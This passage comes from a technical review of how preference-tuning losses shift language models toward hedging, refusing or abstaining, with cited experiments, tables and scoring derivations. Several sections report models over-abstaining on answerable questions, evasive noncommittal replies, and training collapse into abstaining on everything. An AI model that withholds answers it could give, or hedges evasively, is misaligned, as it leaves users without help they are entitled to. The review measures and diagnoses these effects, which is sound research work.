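$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(x \mid y) + \log \pi(y) - \log \pi(x)$$

The first term on the right measures how relevant the reply is to the prompt, and the second measures how common the reply is in general. "That's a great question" scores high on the second term for any prompt. They argue that a reference model cancels this advantage as long as the tuned model stays close to it. But when the two models give nearly the same probabilities, the relevance term cancels too. The argument explains why stock replies start with high rewards under SimPO, but not why training would make them more likely.

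### Training a model to refuse

Preference losses can deliberately teach a model to withhold answers. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied three multimodal models trained on 10,000 examples to refuse questions that can't be answered from an image. The table gives the share of 900 such questions that each model refused without any special instruction.

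| | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

ORPO's results were close to those of supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with the supervised term in its loss. SimPO changed little, but this may be due more to its settings than to its loss, since the SimPO run in the blog post also had no effect at a low learning rate.

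The models could not lose correct answers on these questions, because refusal was the right response. Suresh and colleagues found no detectable change in accuracy on MMMU, a general test of multimodal knowledge. The tuned models also refused none of 176 requests to describe an image, but these requests are too easy to show whether a model has started refusing hard questions it could answer.

The smallest model tuned with ORPO used refusal phrases but also tried to answer in up to 33.2% of replies. Counting refusal phrases would therefore overstate how often it abstained.

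*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, warns that preference tuning can make a model abstain too often if the preference data favour abstention. It adds that preference tuning can also correct a model that earlier training made too reluctant to answer.

### Preferring the shorter reply

Training on a proxy that ignores correctness can leave accuracy largely intact. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled two solutions to each maths problem and used SimPO to train two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models to prefer the shorter one, whether or not it was correct. On GSM8K and MATH, average length fell by about 30% to 60%. Accuracy fluctuated during training but showed no significant decline, although they report it only as curves, without exact scores.

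Before training, wrong solutions were much longer than right ones. On MATH, one model's wrong solutions averaged 6,106 tokens and its right ones 2,460. For more than 60% of problems, the shortest of ten solutions was correct, so preferring the shorter solution often meant preferring the correct one. Training made right solutions 10% to 25% shorter, but most of the total reduction in length came from wrong ones.

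The length limit probably helped too. Su and colleagues capped training solutions at about 8,000 tokens, so a solution cut off before reaching an answer was usually the longer one in its pair, and SimPO trained against it. The legal reward instead favored replies that filled the limit. The result might also have been different if some of the sampled replies had been "I don't know", because the rule would then have selected the abstention.

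Shortening replies is riskier when it removes claims instead of reasoning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more factual replies tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. DPO can therefore teach a model to make fewer mistakes by giving much shorter answers that claim less. The researchers set conditions on their preference pairs to guard against this.

### How strong the cases are

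The table ranks the cases by how well they show a model committing less and getting fewer answers right as a result.

| Case | Training signal | Commitment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sahoo and Shenk | Hand-made style reward | Answer rate fell by 79 points | Fell by 43 points |
| 2. *KARL* | Reward for correctness | Often abstained on everything | Fell |
| 3. GRPO run in the blog series | Reward model fitted to preference pairs | Most hedging of any model in the series | Below the original model, above the starting one |
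| 4. Liang and colleagues | DPO on judges' labels | More hedging | No consistent fall |
| 5. Suresh and colleagues | ORPO, DPO and SimPO, trained to refuse | More refusals, especially with ORPO | No detectable change |
| 6. Sample reply in Liao and colleagues | SimPO | One evasive reply | Not measured for this behaviour |
| 7. SimPO run in the blog series | SimPO | Not measured | Above the starting model |

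The legal experiment ranks first because it measured both commitment and accuracy on the same questions, but the token limit may have caused the effect. Neither of the top two cases used preferences. The fourth and fifth used real preference losses and carefully measured their effects on commitment, but found no matching loss of accuracy. Preference tuning can also have the opposite effect, since the models that Nikazad and Ramanujan tuned with DPO flagged fewer of their own mistakes.

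None of these cases shows DPO, SimPO, ORPO or KTO lowering both a model's answer rate and its overall accuracy on the same answerable questions. None links a rise in hedging to length normalisation or to the lack of a reference model. The data that Shuieh and colleagues contaminated with "no answer" labels come closest to showing the first effect, but testing for it would require counting how often the tuned models abstained.

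## Telling evasion apart from lost ability

A tuned model that gets fewer questions right may be withholding answers it could still give, or it may have become worse at finding them. Evasion usually calls for different labels or a different reward, while lost ability calls for gentler training. To find out which has happened, a developer can test the model on the same questions before and after tuning, with nothing else changed.

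### A test in five steps

The first step is to keep the prompt, the decoding settings and the software that runs the model the same, because each can change how often the model answers. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested one model on multiple-choice questions that included "unknown" as an option. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it was listed first and about 95.3% when it was second or third. Compressing another checkpoint's weights raised its answer rate by 3.1 points without any training. Instructions can have a much larger effect. In *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), models declined 33% to 78% of answerable questions when told to answer only from a supplied passage, but 5% to 19% when the prompt let them use their own knowledge.

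The developer then raises the generation limit until almost no reply reaches it. Otherwise a long-winded model can look evasive because its replies are cut off before the answer, as may have happened with the legal model whose answer line came last. In Han's tests, three quarters of the untuned model's replies reached a limit of 700 tokens, but none of a sample of 150 reached a limit of 4,096. Any replies that still reach the limit should be counted separately.

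The third step is to grade commitment separately from correctness, using one judge prompt to check whether a reply commits to an answer and a second to check whether a committed answer is right. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces such a pair of prompts from an existing benchmark. The commitment prompt in that pair also includes whether abstaining would have been correct. A developer should leave that out, since it could sway the judge's verdict.

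The grading rules have to cover borderline replies. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts "Most likely red" as an answer, which suits this test because hedges are counted separately. A request for missing information should count as an abstention. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the replies they both graded for correctness, but both had been marking such requests as wrong answers, so the researchers had to change 247 labels.

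Automated judges are also somewhat unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on items chosen to be uncertain, including political replies graded for hedging. Repeating the prompt, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A shift of a few percentage points in the answer rate could therefore come partly from the judge. The developer should grade both sets of replies more than once and read a sample of each.

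The fourth step is to count hedges in replies of the same length. It is safer to ask both models for a set length than to pick out replies that happen to be equally long, because tuning may have changed which questions get long replies. Han used set lengths to study how often models gave required warnings about investment risk. With no set length, a style-tuned model's rate was about 22 points below the untuned model's. The gap shrank to 3 to 5 points when both had to write 400 or 800 characters, and was undetectable at 100 or 200.

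Finally, the developer repeats the questions that the tuned model avoided and requires it to give a single best answer to each. The developer also gives the starting model the same questions and instruction, in case the instruction itself lowers accuracy.

### Splitting the loss

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 answerable questions before and after tuning, with these invented results.

| | Before | After |
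|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 900 | 600 |
| Right answers | 630 | 450 |
| Answer rate | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy when answered | 70% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 63% | 45% |

Overall accuracy is the answer rate *a* times the accuracy when answered *q*, so its change splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta(aq) = \bar{q}\,\Delta a + \bar{a}\,\Delta q$$

The bars mark the average of the values before and after. The average accuracy when answered is 72.5%, so the 30-point drop in the answer rate contributes −21.75 points. The average answer rate is 75%, so the 5-point rise in accuracy when answered contributes +3.75 points. The two contributions add up to the 18-point fall.

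Averaging is a convention. Weighting the drop in the answer rate by the old accuracy, and the gain in accuracy by the new answer rate, gives −21 and +3. Using the new accuracy and the old answer rate instead gives −22.5 and +4.5. In all three versions, the whole loss comes from answering less.

The gain of 3.75 points may not be an improvement. Suppose the 600 questions that the tuned model answers were all among the original 900, and the starting model also got 450 of them right. The starting model's other 180 right answers were then among the 300 dropped questions, so its accuracy on those was only 60%. Dropping them raises accuracy when answered from 70% to 75%, even if every remaining answer stays the same.

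The split also can't show whether the tuned model could still answer the 300 questions it stopped answering. If it gets 180 of them right when forced to answer, it has kept its ability, and the whole 18-point loss is evasion. If it gets only 60 right, evasion accounts for 6 points and lost ability for 12, provided the starting model still gets 180 right under the same instruction. In that case, most of the new abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong, even though the loss was counted under answering less in the first split.

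Lucky guesses inflate the forced score when there are few options. If blind guessing succeeds with probability *g* and a share *P* of the forced answers are right, the estimated share of questions that the model really knows is

$$\frac{P-g}{1-g}$$

For true-or-false questions, the share of answers the model knows, corrected for guessing, is 2*P* − 1, where *P* is its accuracy when forced to answer. An accuracy of 60% would mean that the model knew only 20% of the answers. Guessing matters much less for questions with open answers, such as names and dates.

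### What happens when models have to answer

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models on logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The researchers then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, the score expected if they knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest.

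That estimate assumes that a model either answers a question reliably or guesses at random. A model that did somewhat better than chance on every question could also score 66%. Forced accuracy also varied widely, from 52.5% to 83.4% across models and datasets. At the low end, GPT-5.4-nano did no better than chance on one dataset, so abstaining may have been appropriate there. But the models chose a meaningless third option, "Cerulean", almost as often as "Unknown", so their abstentions didn't depend on uncertainty alone.

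Thakur and colleagues provide the closest evidence on preference tuning. They tested two models tuned with Trust-Align, which trains models to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) lists Trust-Align as a form of DPO. Each test question was about the video game *Minecraft* and came with five retrieved passages. The table covers the 700 answerable questions. Scores give half credit for partly correct answers, and the answer rates before tuning are calculated from the published scores.

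| | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | about 98% | 43.6% | about 96% | 42.7% |
| Score when answered | 50.3% | 52.2% | 60.5% | 57.4% |
| Overall score | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |

For the smaller model, answering less often accounts for about −27.7 points of the change in score, and the score on answered questions accounts for about +1.3. For the larger model, the figures are about −31 and −2. The starting models had scored 43.2% and 52.4% on the questions that their tuned versions avoided, which were only a little harder than average. Missing documents can't explain most of the abstentions either, because the retrieved passages included the one with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions.

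These preference-tuned models answered fewer answerable questions and got fewer of them right, which the other reported cases of DPO and SimPO don't show. However, the training deliberately taught abstention, so this was probably not a side effect of the loss function. Thakur and colleagues also accepted answers from memory, which the training had discouraged. They didn't force the tuned models to answer, so their results don't rule out that tuning also removed some of the starting models' ability.

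Models can also abstain when they really don't know the answer. *No Answer Needed* (2025) identified a direction in models' internal activations that predicts whether an answer will be right. When models replied "I don't know", their activations consistently scored low along this direction, lower even than for questions they tried and got wrong. The models would probably answer such questions poorly if forced to.

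### A Korean model tuned for style and then for safety

Han applied a similar split to a real training run of Qwen3.8-27B. Han first fine-tuned the model on 519 Korean replies rewritten to be short and mostly free of lists, which cut its median reply from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then used DPO on 2,757 preference pairs to make the model more cautious about social groups.

The main test was KoBBQ, a Korean set of questions about social stereotypes. About half of the questions are ambiguous and the right reply is "unknown", so a lower answer rate on them is an improvement. The rest come with enough context to answer.

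To find out what the style training did, Han trained control models on the same prompts with different target replies, using three training runs of each kind. The table shows the percentage-point change in the answer rate on ambiguous questions from the untuned model's 18.6%.

| Target replies | Changes in the three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short and rewritten for style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
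| Original long replies | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Original replies cut to the same length as the style replies | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, with hedges kept | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

Fine-tuning on the style replies and fine-tuning on the original long ones moved the answer rate in opposite directions, so fine-tuning on these prompts can't by itself explain the changes. The two means differ by 2.34 points, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 3.60. Taken individually, two of the three style runs were not clearly different from the untuned model.

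The other controls don't settle whether length or hedging was responsible. Shortening the original replies also removed many of their hedges, so 51.5% of the long targets contained hedges but only 23.5% of the shortened ones did. Results varied too much across the runs with short, hedged targets to support any conclusion.

The DPO stage had a much larger effect.

| | Untuned | After style training | After style training and DPO |
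|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate, ambiguous questions | 18.6% | 19.9% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy, questions with an answer | 88.2% | 89.8% | 88.6% |

DPO removed most of the unwanted answers and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.25 points. Han also trained a version with a stage on investment warnings between the other two stages. In that version, DPO lowered the ambiguous answer rate from 12.2% to 3.0%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 86.2% to 86.8%. Neither model became generally evasive on this test. Han doesn't report an answer rate for the answerable questions, so the 1.25 lost points could be abstentions or wrong answers.

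The same split works for stereotyped answers if accuracy is replaced with the share of answers that are stereotyped. From the style stage to the DPO stage, stereotyped answers fell from 16.9% to 6.7% of the ambiguous questions that could be scored at both stages. By Han's counts, answering less often accounts for −11.1 points of the change in the averaged split, and a rise in the stereotyped share of answers, from 86.9% to 93.0%, accounts for +0.8 points.

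The share rose mainly because the model switched to "unknown" on 82% of the questions where it had gone against the stereotype, but on only 61% of those where it had followed it. Of the 535 stereotyped answers after DPO, 517 were already stereotyped before it, so the rise doesn't show that DPO made the model more biased. Accuracy on answered questions can rise in the same way when a model stops answering hard ones.

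Han also compared two programs that search replies for the required investment warnings. The table shows how often the stricter program also found a warning when the looser one did.

| Model | Found by the looser program | Confirmed by the stricter one | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 166 | 112 | 0.67 |
| After style training | 64 | 28 | 0.44 |
| Prompted to give warnings | 449 | 427 | 0.95 |
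| Trained to give warnings | 434 | 428 | 0.99 |

Tuning changed the wording of the warnings as well as their number. The programs looked for warnings, but a fixed list of hedges could fail in the same way if a tuned model switches to phrases not on the list. People should therefore check the counts separately for each checkpoint. Han could not confirm afterwards which checkpoint produced each set of investment replies, so these figures are less reliable than the KoBBQ results.

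Counting every unreadable reply as an abstention would also have overstated the DPO model's caution. Across both halves of the test, the original run gave 416 replies that the scoring program could not read. In 146 of them the model did name an option, but the program missed it because the letter was attached to Korean text. On ambiguous questions, the unreadable share was 1.8% in the original run, and 7.2% and 9.3% in two reruns of the DPO stage with different random seeds.

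### When a hedge is useful information

A model that hedges more after tuning has become more informative only if it adds the hedges mainly to wrong answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

Hedging scored only 0.56 on this measure in *Wrong with Confidence*, even though hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The score is low because most answers had no hedge. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so if we only consider whether each answer is hedged, about 70% of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer are ties. Discarding every hedged answer would have removed about 128 wrong answers and 72 right ones, lowering the error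 rate only from 44% to 40%.

Whether such a signal helps a reader depends on how much effort it takes to check an answer. Suppose a check always finds the truth and the effort it takes is equivalent to some fraction of the harm from relying on a wrong answer. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above that fraction. With these error rates, a hedge changes the decision only if the fraction is between 0.40 and 0.64. Below that range the reader should check every answer, and above it, none.

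Tuning on labels from judges that reward hedged wording could easily make hedging a less reliable sign that an answer is wrong. If a model went from hedging 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones to hedging 90% and 88%, it would hedge far more often, but the AUROC for predicting wrong answers from hedging would drop from 0.57 to 0.51. The developer should therefore report hedging rates separately for right and wrong answers, before and after tuning.

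### Tests with answerable and unanswerable questions

The procedure so far uses answerable questions, so a model that abstains always gives up a chance to answer correctly. A model also has to recognise questions it should not answer, and several benchmarks include both kinds.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary details, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the benchmark also measures precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and accuracy on answerable questions.

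The researchers found that extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. In the published stages of Tülu 3, post-training improved abstention recall on most kinds of unanswerable question but not on those with missing context, and the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, lowered recall. The automated judge matched human labels 88% of the time, but the researchers' definition of abstention includes replies that communicate "uncertainty or caveats". A developer who wants to separate hedging from abstention should therefore regrade the replies under stricter rules.

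*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has no category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model being tested. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions, and finds that the usual estimate of whether an answer is wrong doesn't capture whether the question can be answered. A model could thus improve at abstaining when its answer would be wrong but not when the question is unanswerable, or the reverse.

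Closely matched questions make the comparison fairer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses QuestBench, which pairs answerable school maths problems with underspecified ones. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes each unsolvable language puzzle by deleting one example from a solvable one. If a tuned model abstains more on both versions, it has probably become more cautious in general rather than better at noticing missing information.

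DeclineCraft's 300 unanswerable questions are about *Minecraft* features that appeared after the retrieved documents were written. Thakur and colleagues count an abstention as correct only if the model states that it lacks the information. Models often answered instead that the new feature did not exist, and a careless grader might accept that answer as caution.

On these questions, Trust-Align raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.0% to 89.7% in the 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are less impressive when compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. The Trust-Align models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions.

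## Changing the objective so that hedging does not pay

Trust-Align taught models to abstain on unanswerable questions, but the models also abstained on more than half of the answerable ones. To avoid this, a developer has to decide what chance of being right an answer needs before the model should give it, and then build that threshold into the training signal.

### A score with a threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule with a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1−*t*). If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score for giving it is

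$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

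The rule doesn't score style, so "Seven years" and "Seven years, I think, but I'm not certain" both score 1, and the paragraph about Burt's long career scores 0 however careful it sounds. Evasion therefore has the higher expected score only when the answer's chance of being right is below *t*. The rule doesn't measure whether a caveat on a committed answer is useful, so a developer who cares about caveats needs separate labels for them.

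### Training with three-way rewards

Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks, but other researchers have used it as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1. They trained with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same question and was also used in the legal experiment. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the threshold at 0.5, however hard the questions are.

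Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r*, answering has a higher expected reward when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *r*, so the threshold is (1+*r*)/2. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, with answer rates and thresholds calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered | Overall accuracy |
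|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 92.3% | 52.9% | 48.8% |
| −1 | 0 | 99.8% | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 84.6% | 68.2% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 76.2% | 50.5% |

The model behaved much as the rule predicts. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per hundred questions. About 63% of the removed answers were therefore right, which is plausible for answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. However, each row comes from a separate training run, so the close match may be partly luck.

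Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining raised overall accuracy here, but without retrieved documents, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*KARL* compares this reward with several alternatives on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. In *KARL*'s own reward, a wrong answer always scores −1. An abstention scores −1 if at least one of the sampled replies to the question is right, and +1 if none is. For half of the questions in the first stage of training, only right answers earn a reward, which keeps the model from abstaining too early.

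The last three columns of the table show *KARL*'s results for Llama 3.1 8B scored by Kalai and colleagues' rule, per hundred questions. A model that always abstained would score 0 in all three.

| Training | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered | Overall accuracy | Score, *t* = 0.25 | Score, *t* = 0.5 | Score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% | 20 | −17 | −127 |
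| Reward for right answers only | 100% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 42 | 13 | −75 |
| Three-way reward | 46.4% | 75.2% | 34.9% | 31 | 23 | 0 |
| *KARL* | 59.4% | 71.9% | 42.7% | 37 | 26 | −7 |
| DPO on ranked pairs | 69.3% | 41.4% | 28.7% | 15 | −12 | −93 |

The best of these methods depends on the threshold the developer chooses. Rewarding only right answers is best at 0.25, *KARL* at 0.5 and the three-way reward at 0.75, where it barely beats saying nothing.

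With eight samples per question, *KARL*'s reward would often discourage abstention on questions that the model usually gets wrong, because a model with a 10% chance of being right on each sample produces at least one right answer 57% of the time.

### Why a penalty can fail in training

The three-way reward can make a model abstain on everything, and in *KARL*'s runs this collapse was worst with the smallest batches. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) found that penalty rewards led to fewer correct submissions, longer attempts and more attempts cut off by the length limit.

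Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a model answers with probability *a*. The effects on that probability of the reward and of the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model are both proportional to *a*(1−*a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both effects weaken as the model approaches total abstention.

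The collapse can begin only if answering everything loses points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right is below *t*. Questions must also share parameters, so that the pressure to abstain on hard questions spreads to easy ones. During the collapse, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested by Che and colleagues stopped answering questions that it could still solve. Their proof covers simplified models, and an ordinary language model doesn't meet all of its conditions. Even so, it would be sensible to start with a threshold below the model's current accuracy and raise it later.

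GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention scored +1.73 with a penalty of 1. Raising the penalty to 9 makes the standard deviation nine times as large, along with each reward's distance from the group average, so the score is still +1.73. The penalty's size directly affects the scores only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that few groups contained all three.

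This explains why several researchers had trouble training one model for many thresholds, with the threshold or penalty written in the prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, changing the penalty in the prompt moved the abstention rate by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also shrank the rewards for high thresholds during training, because the largest penalties would otherwise dominate the updates. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At 0.9, its accuracy was still 9 points below the threshold.

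Another approach is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the reward for a right answer. In its usual form, this score subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected loss is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

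and it is smallest when *c* equals *p*. The developer then hides answers whose stated confidence is below *t*, and can change *t* without retraining. Che and colleagues recommend the same approach, because a model that always answers can't collapse into silence. Its cost is that the developer's software must apply the threshold, and that the reported confidence has to be well calibrated on the questions users ask.

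### The same threshold in preference pairs

A developer who uses DPO can build a threshold into the preference pairs. The derivation below doesn't come from a published paper, and no experiment cited here tests it.

For each question, the developer samples an answer from the model and pairs it with a reply that commits to nothing, such as "I don't know" or the paragraph about Burt's career. The developer marks the sampled answer as chosen if it is right, and otherwise marks the noncommittal reply as chosen.

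The answer wins with probability *p*, so under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap *g* between answering and not answering satisfies σ(*g*) = *p*, which gives

$$g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap changes sign at *p* = 0.5, the same threshold as with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. To move it, the developer multiplies the loss on every pair with a wrong answer by a weight *w*. For a question with a given *p*, the expected loss and its minimum are

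$$-p\log\sigma(g) - w(1-p)\log\sigma(-g), \qquad g = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log w$$

With *w* = *t*/(1−*t*), the gap is zero exactly when *p* = *t*. A threshold of 0.75 gives a weight of 3. This weight lowers the gap from 0.41 to −0.69 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and from 2.20 to 1.10 for one with a 90% chance.

The result depends on several assumptions. The gap describes committed answers as a group, but on the training questions a model can learn which answers are right. The threshold therefore matters mainly on new questions, and only if the model's internal activations contain some information about its chance of being right. The sampled answers must also come from the model in training, because a stronger model's answers provide little information about this model's *p*. The developer needs fresh samples as training changes the model.

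Discarding pairs moves the threshold too. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the developer discards pairs until equal numbers have right and wrong answers. This has the same effect as weighting the wrong ones by 4, which sets the threshold at 0.8. Errors in the answer key matter most at high thresholds. If the key marks 5% of right answers as wrong, an answer with a 94% chance of being right appears to have about an 89% chance, and falls below a threshold of 0.9.

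Finally, a reward gap of zero in DPO means that the trained model has the same odds of answering as the reference model, not that it answers half the time. If there are two possible replies, β is 0.1 and the reference model answers 96% of the time, an unweighted model at the optimum would abstain more often than it answers only when *p* is below about 0.42, not 0.5.

The nearest published test is the DPO experiment in *KARL*, which sampled several replies to each question, used their consistency to rank answers, abstentions and errors, and tuned the model on the resulting pairs. On Natural Questions, Llama's answer rate fell from 94.0% to 69.3%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed, so it had learned to abstain without learning which questions to abstain on. As with Trust-Align, DPO lowered both the answer rate and overall accuracy on answerable questions, and in both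 cases the pairs were meant to teach abstention.

Qwen did better on the same questions. Its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 34% to 44%, and its overall accuracy rose from 23.0% to 24.9%. But on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, it abstained less after tuning and its overall accuracy fell from 49.7% to 41.7%. Pairs like these need testing on questions outside the training set.

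### Keeping the chosen response likely

The changes so far affect what training rewards. Others change the loss to keep it from making the chosen response less likely. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside DPO's sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l) - \beta\lambda\max(0,\,-\rho(y_w))\big)$$

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. With β = 0.1, DPO gives a loss of 0.474 when the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, and the same loss when they are −1 and −6. DPO-Positive with λ = 5 leaves the first loss unchanged but raises the second to 0.693, its value before training.

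A loss that keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely can still let the answer rate fall. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Seven", the right answer, 30% of the time, with "Nine" 30% of the time, and with "Based", the start of the vague paragraph, 40% of the time. If the loss holds "Seven" at 30%, training can still cut "Nine" to 0.1% and raise "Based" to 69.9%. The model then gives the right answer as often as before, but its answer rate has fallen from 60% to about 30%.

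Pang and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, also from 2024, instead adds supervised training on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x)$$

This raises the probability of "Seven" directly, so less of the lost probability can go to "Based". CPO and ORPO contain similar terms. The drawbacks are that the model also imitates evasive chosen responses and that the developer has to choose λ.

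*Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) measured how adding a likelihood term to DPO affected a retrieval model, which finds passages by generating short identifiers for them. A separate model scored the passages between 0 and 1. Adding the term raised the average score from 0.490 to 0.527 when training started from an early checkpoint, but only from 0.651 to 0.657 when it started from the final checkpoint, where the model was already good. *ECHO* found that a likelihood term did not prevent collapse into broken text. No result cited here shows that such a term reduces hedging.

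### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a likelihood term with limits on how far training can push. Their loss has no reference model. Written with averages per token, as in the paper's appendix, its three parts are

$$-\lambda_w\,\bar{\ell}_w \;+\; \lambda_l\,\frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log\pi(y_{l,t})-\delta\big)^{p} \;+\; \lambda_d\,\max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

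Here ℓ̄<sub>w</sub> is the average log-probability of the chosen response, Δ is that average minus the rejected response's average, and softplus(*z*) = log(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>) is a smooth version of max(0, *z*). The exponent *p* is a setting, not a probability of being right.

The likelihood term raises the probability of the chosen response. The softplus term penalizes the model for making any token of the rejected response very unlikely. With the published settings of δ = 1.25 and *p* = 2.5, the unweighted penalty is 0.04 for a token with probability 0.9, 0.4 for one with probability 0.29 and 21 for one with probability 0.01. The last term widens the gap between the responses but has no effect once Δ reaches *m<sub>h</sub>*, which is 1.5.

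Afanasyev and Iov tuned three models on UltraFeedback after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the models' scores on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, where a language model gives replies to multi-turn prompts a grade out of ten.

| | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3 4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
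| Gemma 3 4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

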